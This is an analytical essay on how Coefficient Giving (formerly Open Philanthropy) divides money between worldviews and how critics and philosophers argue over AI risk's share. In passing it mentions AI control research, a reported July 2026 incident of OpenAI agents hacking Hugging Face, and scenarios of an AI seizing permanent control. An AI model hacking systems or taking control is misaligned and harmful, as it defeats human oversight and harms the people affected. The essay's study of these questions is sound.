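# Critiques of worldview diversification as applied to AI risk funding

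## The funder, its worldviews and the three complaints

Worldview diversification is a rule for dividing a large philanthropic budget. A donor who follows it puts substantial money behind each of several plausible views about what does the most good, instead of putting everything behind the view that looks best. Karnofsky set out the rule in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had co-founded. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still follows the rule. It is also one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, the risk that advanced AI systems do catastrophic harm because people misuse them or because nobody can control them. How it divides its budget therefore strongly affects how much money that work receives.

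Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its funding for AI safety alone is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Some critics want more of the money to go to AI, and some want less. Others think the donors' wishes settle the matter, whatever worldview diversification implies.

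### Who advises and who owns the money

In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation, Good Ventures. They asked for advice on running it from GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell was recommending proven global health charities to individual donors. With the couple, it set up a second project, GiveWell Labs, to investigate any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project turned to global catastrophic risks (risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic) and scientific research in 2013, and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It began its AI funding in 2015.

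According to GiveWell (2017), the two organisations separated in June 2017. They now have separate money, staff and governing bodies, though Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on one of Coefficient Giving's boards.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, Tuna said in Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She and Moskovitz chose to build a separate organisation whose research other donors could also use. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it stayed separate for the same reason when its partnership with Good Ventures deepened. Other donors arrived late. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, roughly a fifth of that year's total. Smith (2026) reported in September, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away since its start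 came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

Legally, Coefficient Giving is mainly an adviser. Most of its staff work for a limited liability company or a research nonprofit, neither of which makes grants. The staff investigate and recommend grants, and other bodies award the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation among these bodies, along with a public charity, a social welfare organisation and several donor-advised funds (accounts through which donors direct their gifts). Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple who are Coefficient Giving's largest clients, also help to govern it. Tuna chairs the boards of both the company and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both.

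In January 2018 Open Philanthropy described a process in which staff would make their own estimates of the key quantities, discuss their differences and work out median values. The exercise was meant to inform the funders of Good Ventures, who would "make the final call" on how to divide their capital between worldviews.

### Worldviews and buckets

Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or method, and they are often hard to separate. His clearest example compared malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated at the time that a charity distributing nets could save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25%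 better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's will conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, while someone who accepts the same figures but thinks that hens do not suffer in a way that matters will conclude that the campaigns do no good at all.

Worldviews also differ in time horizon. A person with a long-termist worldview judges grants mainly by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation, and might fund research on controlling AI because human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. A near-termist judges grants by the good they do for people alive now or within a few decades, and might fund malaria nets. A near-termist who expects transformative AI soon and thinks it dangerous also has reason to fund AI safety, for the sake of people already living. Transformative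 AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

A bucket is a share of the money that the funder assigns to one worldview and spends by that worldview's standard. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for a cluster of long-termist buckets, and about 10% for a "straightforward charity" bucket that would follow GiveWell's recommendations. An AI grant in a long-termist bucket has to compete with grants for pandemic preparedness, but not with grants for malaria nets.

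Arguments about the size of the buckets rely on two more ideas, expected value and diminishing returns. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of saving a million lives has the same expected value as saving 10,000 lives for certain. Returns diminish when each extra dollar does less good as a cause receives more money. Karnofsky's rough guess in 2016 was that, once a cause such as AI risk had tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

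Comparing expected values also requires a common unit. Coefficient Giving holds that worldviews often lack one (philosophers call such worldviews incommensurable), and that there may be, for example, no fixed rate for weighing the relief of a hen's suffering against a child's survival.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which replaces the 2016 essay as the official statement, lists four worldviews:

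- Global health and wellbeing, which gives priority to evidence, feedback and measurable gains in people's lives, often the lives of the world's poorest.
- Global catastrophic risk, which gives priority to preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. AI risk belongs here, beside biosecurity.
- Scientific and technological progress, which gives priority to improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
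- The animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern beyond humans and favours work such as the hen campaigns.

Coefficient Giving does not present the list as exhaustive. It divides money among the four according to how credible it finds each one overall, and it claims no precise formula.

### What a grant buys

Funding for AI risk mostly pays people to study, measure and plan. The largest grants go to technical safety research. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which develops methods for preventing a model from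 causing harm even if it is working against its users. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Policy grants fund think tanks that draft government responses to AI. Related grants fund public information, such as tests of whether a model could assist a cyberattack, and include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the pace of AI progress.

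Training is the third thing the funder pays for. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford meant to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project started with a cohort of five fellows and became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

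A global health grant usually buys goods and their delivery. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives the example of $62.6 million for the charity Malaria Consortium to distribute more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in four Nigerian states. The nets should protect over 27 million people, at a little over $2 a person. Another $13.7 million pays for vaccination teams in a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where many children have never had a vaccine. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced what was then its largest grant of any kind, for nets in the same country. It made the $276 million grant together with GiveWell, and Good Ventures supplied $212 million of the total.

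Global health grants face a numerical funding bar, a minimum amount of good they must be expected to do per dollar. Since July 2026 that bar has been one year of healthy life for every $100, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Grants meant to make a catastrophe less likely have no similar bar, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. For these causes, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating, and its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking proposals against each other. So an outsider cannot compare funding bars to learn whether the last million dollars for AI risk did more good than the last million for bed nets.

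### Too little, too much, or whatever the donors want

The complaint that AI receives too little rests on the size of the stakes. If advanced AI could end humanity's future or permanently shrink it, even a slight reduction in that danger may be worth more than anything else the money could buy, and a rule that reserves large sums for other causes gives up most of the good the donors could do. In 2016, Karnofsky reported a strong form of this view, writing that some people think it best to focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so are more than 99% likely to be misguided. A more modest form counts only people alive today and holds that AI endangers enough of them to outrank global health by near-termist standards.

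Philosophical argument is relevant to the strong form because the disagreement is about how far to trust expected value when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. The modest form depends on forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is and on cost-effectiveness estimates that count only people alive today.

Other critics say that AI receives too much money. Some doubt the danger, and Smith notes that Coefficient Giving has become a target for people in the AI industry who believe that safety fears are overstated. A critic could also accept the danger but doubt that the grants reduce it. On that view, a speculative programme is taking money that could have paid for bed nets and vaccines. A harsher criticism is that some AI safety grants did harm, for example by speeding up the technology they were meant to make safe. This is a problem of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether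 an action's overall effect is good or bad.

Forecasts and the forecasters' track records also matter to this complaint. Cost-effectiveness estimates help in judging whether the grants are worth the money, and case histories help in judging whether particular grants backfired. Both sides need grant records to establish how much AI receives and which other causes receive less as a result.

The remaining complaint is about how the split is decided, and someone can make it without a view on how much should go to AI. It holds that Tuna and Moskovitz fund what they care about, and that worldviews are a justification added afterwards. In one version, the global health grants are respectable cover for the AI spending. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a broader case against large-scale giving in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate held in July 2026.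 He regards big philanthropy as an exercise of private power that any democracy should scrutinise, whoever the donor is and however good the reasons. The complaint about the split applies to Coefficient Giving in particular because the organisation offers reasons for its split. Coefficient Giving has itself said that money misses its best uses partly because donors' preferences dominate.

Nobody disputes that the donors have the last word, and Coefficient Giving openly follows their wishes on some matters. Reid attributes the recent acceleration in giving primarily to Moskovitz and Tuna's desire to spend faster. But the complaint is about how the funding is divided, which Reid's explanation doesn't address. Testing the complaint requires comparing when the shares changed, as shown in the grant records, with the reasons the donors and their staff gave at the time and with changes in the policy's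 wording from 2016 onwards.

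## The argument for splitting the money between worldviews

Karnofsky began his 2016 argument for diversification with the argument against it. Investors spread their money because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling it would help. Donors face nothing like bankruptcy when their grants achieve nothing, so those who want to do the most good should maximise expected value and accept a real chance of total failure. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest but has only a 1% chance of being right, it is still about 100 times better in expectation and should get all the money.

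Karnofsky's reply depends on the funder being deeply unsure which worldview is best and on returns diminishing strongly within each one. He did not recommend the rule to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the others.

### What diminishing returns can justify

In a footnote to the essay, Open Philanthropy gives the central calculation for a funder with $100 million and ten plausible worldviews. If $10 million does one unit of good under each of nine worldviews and five units under the tenth, splitting the money evenly yields 9 + 5 = 14 units. Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does twice the good, so putting all $100 million behind the best worldview would yield 2 × 5 = 10 units. The even split therefore does 1.4 times as much good.

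The result depends heavily on the assumption that the best worldview is five times as good as the others. If it is *k* times as good, even spreading yields *k* + 9 and concentration yields 2*k*. The two are equal at *k* = 9, and concentration yields more above that.

A funder can also favour the best worldview without giving it everything. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the good done by *x* dollars is proportional to *x* to the power 0.30. If the same sum does *k* times as much good when spent on the best worldview as on any other, the ideal split gives the best worldview *k* to the power 1.43 times as much money as each of the others, because the last dollar then does equal good everywhere. For *k* = 5, that is about ten times as much.

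| How many times better the best worldview is | Even spread (units) | All on the best (units) | Ideal split (units) | Best worldview's ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 19 | 20 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 109 | 200 | 201.7 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 2,000 | 2,000.6 | 99.95% |

At *k* = 1,000, the other nine worldviews would share about $460,000 out of every $1 billion. They get any money only because, under this formula, the first dollars in any cause do unlimited good per dollar. Karnofsky himself wrote that the argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, and that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

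The guess about returns is also rough and old. Karnofsky was thinking of causes that got tens of millions of dollars a year, and the AI safety budget is now on track to pass $1 billion. On his curve, a tenfold increase in a budget cuts the good done by the last dollar to a fifth. But many more people and organisations work on AI safety now than in 2016, so the field can probably absorb far more money than his curve implies. Karnofsky also saw little sign of falling returns in cash transfers to the world's poorest people.

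A further footnote allows for mistakes. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is worth 1,000 units, and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money evenly then yields at least 1,008 units, because some of it is sure to reach the hidden winner. Concentrating on the apparent best yields about 208, so diversifying does nearly five times as much good. Most of this advantage comes from the assumption about mistakes. It gives every worldview a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 units, so the apparent best is worth 104 units in expectation and each of the others 100.8. The gap between them shrinks from fivefold to about 3%. Someone who thinks the errors are smaller, or that one worldview could be worth far more than the others, will not get the same result.

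### Why Karnofsky thinks the worldviews are close

Karnofsky wrote that he tends to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". He attributed this to something like cluster thinking, a way of making decisions he had described two years earlier in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model. Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research slightly raises the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates how much good each does per dollar, then discounts for doubt. They cut the space charity's score by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then successively cut the remainder by 75% for doubts about the charity's competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the better record of charities like the vaccination one.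 Together, these discounts divide the score by 8,000, but the space charity still ranks higher because its initial estimate was so large.

A cluster thinker instead asks what each of several perspectives recommends and weighs each recommendation by its robustness, meaning how likely it is to survive further information and reflection. A larger claimed benefit does not give a recommendation more weight, so a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts for no more than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

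Karnofsky prefers this method mainly because a single error can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, which relies on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should be one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the resulting estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also notes that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any single one dominate.

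Karnofsky concedes that cluster thinking can, oddly, give equal weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". It also offers no rule for how much weight a fragile argument should keep. The returns arithmetic depends on cluster thinking to bring *k* down from the thousands into the range where splitting the money does more good. A critic who trusts the large numbers more than Karnofsky does can accept the arithmetic and still want almost all the money to go to one cause.

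Karnofsky's practical arguments do not require the worldviews to be close. Staff who already know a field can expand its funding quickly if it later comes to look much stronger. A funder with several long-shot causes can also learn more from its record, because a run of failures in one cause is weak evidence about its judgement. Karnofsky thought that grants on AI risk, for example, would more likely than not have no impact. These are good reasons to stay involved in several fields, but they do not require large budgets. In 2016 he thought that a cause gained hugely from one full-time member of staff, supported by one to three part-time colleagues, and much less from additional people.

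### When worldviews have no common unit

By January 2018, Open Philanthropy was relying more on the argument that worldviews are hard to compare at all. Its post contrasts a "default approach", which scores every grant on one scale, with dividing the money into buckets, and uses chickens as the worked example.

Suppose a funder gives a 50% probability to each of two moral views. On the animal-inclusive view, a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and on the human-centric view it counts for nothing. The default approach averages these values and treats a chicken as worth 0.5% of a human. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens then ranks above one that helps 1,000 people, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens ranks below it.

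That calculation uses the human as its unit, but the funder could equally use the chicken. A human is then worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. The average is about 500 million chickens to one human, so no realistic chicken grant can compete. The two calculations use the same probabilities and moral views but lead to opposite conclusions. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it. A similar problem arises between long-termists and near-termists, who disagree about how much the existence of a large, happy future population matters compared with making existing people better off.

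Open Philanthropy also objected that the default approach begs the question. Many near-termists distrust speculative estimates of effects on the distant future. A funder who assigns that distrust a probability and enters it into an expected-value calculation has already adopted the method the sceptic rejects, and the speculative number will usually dominate the result. The objection is fair, but splitting the money also begs the question, because reserving half for the sceptic gives the sceptic's doubts a lot of weight before anyone has shown that they are sound. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not identify a procedure fair to both sides.

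The post makes an exception in a footnote. Open Philanthropy would have been content with the default approach if the only doubt about chickens were whether they are conscious, because that is a question of fact. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is also a question of fact, so by the same reasoning, if someone doubts AI risk only because the probability seems low, that doubt should be counted through expected value rather than given a separate bucket. The case for a bucket is stronger when the doubter rejects the moral premise or distrusts the whole method of estimation.

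The post also appeals to an intuition about exceptional bargains. Suppose a funder is dividing $100 million between hen campaigns, worth the equivalent of 5 human life-years per dollar, and GiveWell's charities, which provide one life-year for $500. The hen campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would provide 2 million life-years for $1 million. At 2 life-years per dollar, it is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual health grant but still less cost-effective than the hen campaigns. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway, and an even stronger one for similar bargains that a strict long-termist would pass over.

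### Agreements between worldviews

If worldviews have no common unit of value, a funder can treat them as people with different goals who have to agree on how to spend the money. Karnofsky did this in 2016 with a version of the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules before learning what position they will hold.

Suppose ten people each favor a different cause, and each has an equal chance of being the one who receives $100 million. By each person's own standard, spending $100 million on their cause does 2 units of good, and spending $10 million does 1 unit. Without an agreement, each has a 10% chance of doing 2 units, an expectation of 0.2. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give $10 million to each cause, everyone is sure of 1 unit, which is five times as much, although the winner does half as much as they could have done alone. Because each person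 uses only their own standard, nobody has to compare the value of helping chickens with that of helping humans. The agreement helps only if returns diminish. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect 1 unit with or without it. The argument also requires the funder to accept that an agreement nobody made is a reason to act.

An equal division is the obvious starting point, but Open Philanthropy called it "blunt and unprincipled" in 2018 and proposed several adjustments. The simplest was to give more money to the worldviews that staff found more credible.

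Another adjustment was for "total value at stake". Suppose a funder thinks worldview A has an 80% chance of being right and worldview B 20%, but B's opportunities, if B is right, are 1,000 times as good as A's. An expected-value calculation then favours B by 250 to one. Open Philanthropy planned to move money towards worldviews like B, though less than the calculation implied. But comparing what is at stake under each worldview requires a common unit of value, and whether one exists is in doubt. Open Philanthropy noticed this conflict and gave it as a reason for ending up somewhere between the two approaches.

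It also proposed "fairness agreements", deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew how the facts would turn out. In its example, long-termist buckets gain money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse within 100 years proves to be above some level, and near-termist buckets gain money if it is below another. Both sides can benefit from such a deal. Long-termists might accept $15 million less in a low-risk world in return for $10 million more in a high-risk one, where their grants do far more good. If the two worlds are equally likely, near-termists gain $2.5 million on average.

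Open Philanthropy suggested imagining that the worldviews had made this deal before anyone studied global catastrophic risks, and then enforcing it with current knowledge. It argued that if its views on transformative AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other donors were trying. It therefore expected long-termist causes to benefit from fairness agreements. This, together with the value at stake, was much of why it expected to give them at least half of all available capital.

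So the 2018 method both protected other causes' funding from AI and supplied a reason to give AI risk more money as the evidence of danger grew. But Open Philanthropy named no risk levels for the deal, and because the bargain was imaginary, there is no record of what the parties expected. In practice, the funder would use its own opinion of AI risk to decide whether the risk was surprisingly high.

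Coefficient Giving has since simplified the argument, dropping the fairness agreements from its current statement. It now calls incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, and treats diminishing returns as a supporting reason that would hold even if a common scale existed. It grants that its philosophical position is controversial and that following it means failing to maximise good by any single standard. It finds this acceptable, but says it might choose differently if it came to believe one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

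The newer argument is harder to refute with a large estimate of the value of AI work, because its premise is that the worldviews share no measure of value. But it is incomplete, because even if nobody can show that giving everything to AI is best when two worldviews truly cannot be compared, this does not show that a 50–50 split, or any other split, is better. To justify a split, the funder needs a further principle about how to treat rival moral views, and philosophers have tried to supply one.

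### Parliaments and bargaining

Bostrom (2009) sketched a model in which a person's moral theories are represented in an imaginary parliament. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it in more detail. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote.

Under ordinary majority voting, 60 long-termist delegates could outvote 40 near-termists and control the whole budget. Newberry and Ord propose "proportional chances voting", in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The long-termists would then face a 40% chance of losing the whole budget, which gives them a reason to offer a compromise. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes actually wins, so that an option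 with hardly any support can't win by luck.

A theory does not get more delegates for implying that more is at stake. Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage over maximising expected choiceworthiness, which applies expected-value reasoning across moral theories. Under that approach, a theory with a tiny probability can determine every decision if the stakes it implies are large enough, a problem known as fanaticism. But the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Taking all decisions at once would prevent this, but nobody could work out the answer.

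Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. For each theory, they take the gain from an agreement over no agreement and raise it to the power of the person's credence in that theory. The solution is the option with the largest product of these terms.

One of their examples is a donor dividing a fixed budget between poverty and animal welfare. Suppose each theory assigns value only to its own cause, and each gets nothing without an agreement. If the donor has credence *p* in the theory that favours poverty, and poverty receives a share *s*, the product is *s* to the power *p* times (1 − *s*) to the power (1 − *p*). It is largest when *s* = *p*, so a theory with 60% credence gets 60% of the money. Treating one cause as 1,000 times as important multiplies the product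 by the same factor for every split, so the best split doesn't change. In the returns calculation, the same change moved the best worldview's share from about half to 99.95%.

This comes very close to Coefficient Giving's policy of dividing money by credibility, and it works even when returns do not diminish. But in that case, splitting the budget 60–40 and holding a lottery for the whole budget with the same odds are equally good under the model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, and I would be surprised if a foundation's board were.

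The answer can also depend on how a person groups decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. If she treats the choices separately, under the model she tosses a coin for each. If she treats them together, she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, because the donation matters more under the utilitarian theory and the killing matters more under common-sense morality. Since no principle determines which decisions to group together, there is no principled way to settle how much money should go to reducing extinction risk.

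In that 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of expected-value reasoning that first rescales the theories' scores to have a similar spread. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which approach is better.

Others have defended proportional splitting more directly. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a model that gives each moral theory resources in proportion to credence and then lets the theories bargain. Harry Lloyd makes a similar argument in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. They think no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports the practice, and they develop a bargaining theory that does. A model that starts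 by dividing money in proportion to credence assumes much of what a critic of Coefficient Giving would dispute. Still, this work shows that a funder can have coherent reasons to split its money without believing that the causes are about equally good.

### Gains from trade between buckets

Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year, whatever opportunities come up, wastes money by the standards of every worldview involved.

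Suppose an AI bucket and a global health bucket each receive $100 million a year. The first year is a good one for health. Another $10 million there would save 3,000 lives, while the last $10 million in the AI bucket buys only one unit of risk reduction. In the second year the position reverses: another $10 million for AI would buy three units, and the last $10 million for health saves only 1,000 lives. If the AI bucket gives $10 million to health in the first year and gets it back in the second, the results over the two years are:

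- AI loses one unit and gains three, a net gain of two units.
- Health gains 3,000 lives and loses 1,000, a net gain of 2,000 lives.

Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Recognising it doesn't require an exchange rate between lives and risk reduction, so the funder can't defend the fixed buckets by saying that the two are incommensurable. The buckets also imply inconsistent values. In the first year the funder acts as if a unit of risk reduction were worth more than 3,000 lives, and in the second as if it were worth less than 334.

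Sempere considers letting the buckets trade, but objects that the exchange rate would depend on each side's bargaining position. He would rather have the funder estimate how much it values different outcomes and spend accordingly. He acknowledges that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, and recommends paying for better ones.

Richard Ngo replied beneath the post that the problem comes from fixing the yearly amounts, and that a funder with a single worldview would have it too. Each bucket could save money or borrow against its own future budget. In the example, if the AI bucket saves $10 million for the second year and the health bucket spends $10 million of its second-year money early, both gain as much as they would by trading. Sempere conceded the point, but he still objected to relative values that shift with circumstances, and noted that borrowing cannot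 reproduce every useful trade.

Ngo's reply also fits what Open Philanthropy had planned. Under the 2018 framework, each bucket would compare a grant with the value of the last dollar it expected to spend, and could save the money if the grant fell short. But Open Philanthropy also intended to keep budgets fairly stable from year to year, which would forgo some gains. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, defended that stability, arguing that animal welfare organisations could hardly function if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead.

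A commenter writing as MichaelStJules objected to the remedy, arguing that a funder must choose a scale before estimating the relative value of different outcomes, and that the original problem was the lack of an uncontroversial scale. Sempere answered that the money came from one person, who could reflect on what he valued much as he might estimate a probability. Ngo doubted that reflection would produce a single set of values, and thought worldview diversification was a fairly good description of how he would reason if asked.

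Trading between buckets is particularly risky for AI funding. Ngo imagined a case in which people who hold the AI worldview grow more alarmed every year, so the AI bucket keeps borrowing from the farm animal bucket on the promise of repayment when their alarm eases. The money might never be repaid, even though the farm animal bucket exists partly to protect its cause in case the AI worldview is badly wrong. As a safeguard, Ngo suggested that people who hold the AI worldview make concrete predictions about what would raise or lower their alarm, though he thought working these out would take a good deal of new research.

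## The expected-value argument that AI risk should get nearly everything

In Ngo's example, the people running the AI bucket could also argue that they should never repay what they borrow. Their case would run as follows:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Money spent now can slightly reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.
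3. Because so many lives depend on it, even a slight reduction does more good in expectation than anything the money could do for people alive today.
4. AI is the largest existential risk, and the one that money can reduce most cheaply.
5. So donors who want to do the most good should give nearly all their money to work on AI risk.

AI does not appear until step 4. A donor could accept everything before it and spend the money on preventing pandemics.

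### From a large future to existential risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at about 10¹³ and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

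Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a negligible part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that, for a utilitarian, the instruction to maximise total welfare simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

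The conclusion holds only if donors count creating a happy life as a benefit, much like saving one. People with a person-affecting view don't count it, and think extinction is bad only for those who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not automatically outrank everything else. He added that a person-affecting utilitarian would also have a reason to speed up technology if some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space.

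The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so a large future is not enough to make long-term giving worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, answer this with the idea of a persistent state, a condition likely to last a very long time once the world enters it. Extinction is the clearest example. If a grant changes the probability that the world enters such a state, its expected effects do not fade. The argument also requires donors to give later welfare the same weight as present welfare. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the argument would fail if donors discounted later welfare at even a modest rate, though they note that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

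Their main estimate is that at least 10²⁴ people will live in the future, in expectation. They repeat every calculation with two lower figures, because some readers will distrust a number that comes from small chances of settling the galaxy. The first, 10¹⁸, is what a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would contribute. The second, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives in each century.

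### From existential risk to AI

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance that, within a century, AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They consider this highly conservative, because expert estimates tended to fall between 1% and 10%. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which would reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that would save an expected one billion lives, or one life per dollar.

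They compare this with bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, and make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the expected number of lives, or their equivalent, saved per $100.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
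| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At $4,000 a life, the $62.6 million grant to Malaria Consortium for nets in Nigeria would save about 15,650 people. On the smallest estimate of the future's size, the same sum spent on AI safety would save 62.6 million lives in expectation, or 4,000 times as many. But it would have only about a one in 1.6 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and would save nobody if it didn't.

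On the smallest estimate, AI is the only long-term cause that beats nets, but it has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures start from an estimated one-in-150-million chance of a collision this century and an estimated cost of at most $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids. The pandemic figures assume that spending $250 billion on health systems in general would reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%, a deliberately cautious assumption about work not designed to prevent extinction. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence, and the 1% is their own judgement. AI's 5,000-fold advantage over pandemic preparedness is therefore poor evidence for step 4, because it comes from comparing a guess with an estimate chosen to be low.

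In *Against longtermism*, Masrani objected to a 2020 draft, arguing that anyone willing to fiddle with the numbers could use its reasoning to defund any charity. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the numbers have to be extreme before the argument fails. Nets do more good if the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the risk from AI is 0.001% and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. They think it unreasonable to believe all three, though they accept that others disagree. Their reply has some force, because even with the smallest future, their estimate of what AI spending achieves could be 4,000 times too high before nets did as much good. But this margin depends on the future being as long as they suppose.

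Greaves and MacAskill also consider a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. That person would probably have known nothing about the value of science and might have supported spreading Christianity by violence. They answer that donors can still act reasonably on what they know, and that AI safety work is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

The case for reducing AI risk has a philosophical advantage over the case for preventing asteroid strikes and pandemics. In some of the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI system, or a dictator who uses one, takes permanent control of a large civilisation without causing extinction. Preventing this would improve the lives of people or other conscious beings who will exist anyway, so a donor can value it without believing that it is good to create more lives. Such a takeover would be worth preventing even if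 the future were likely to contain more suffering than happiness.

An argument for spending the next dollar on AI risk may not justify spending nearly the whole budget on it. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk, and they called this neglect crucial to their argument. They were not sure that long-termism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on such causes. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of long-termism, and that justifying much larger investments would require a more expansive form.

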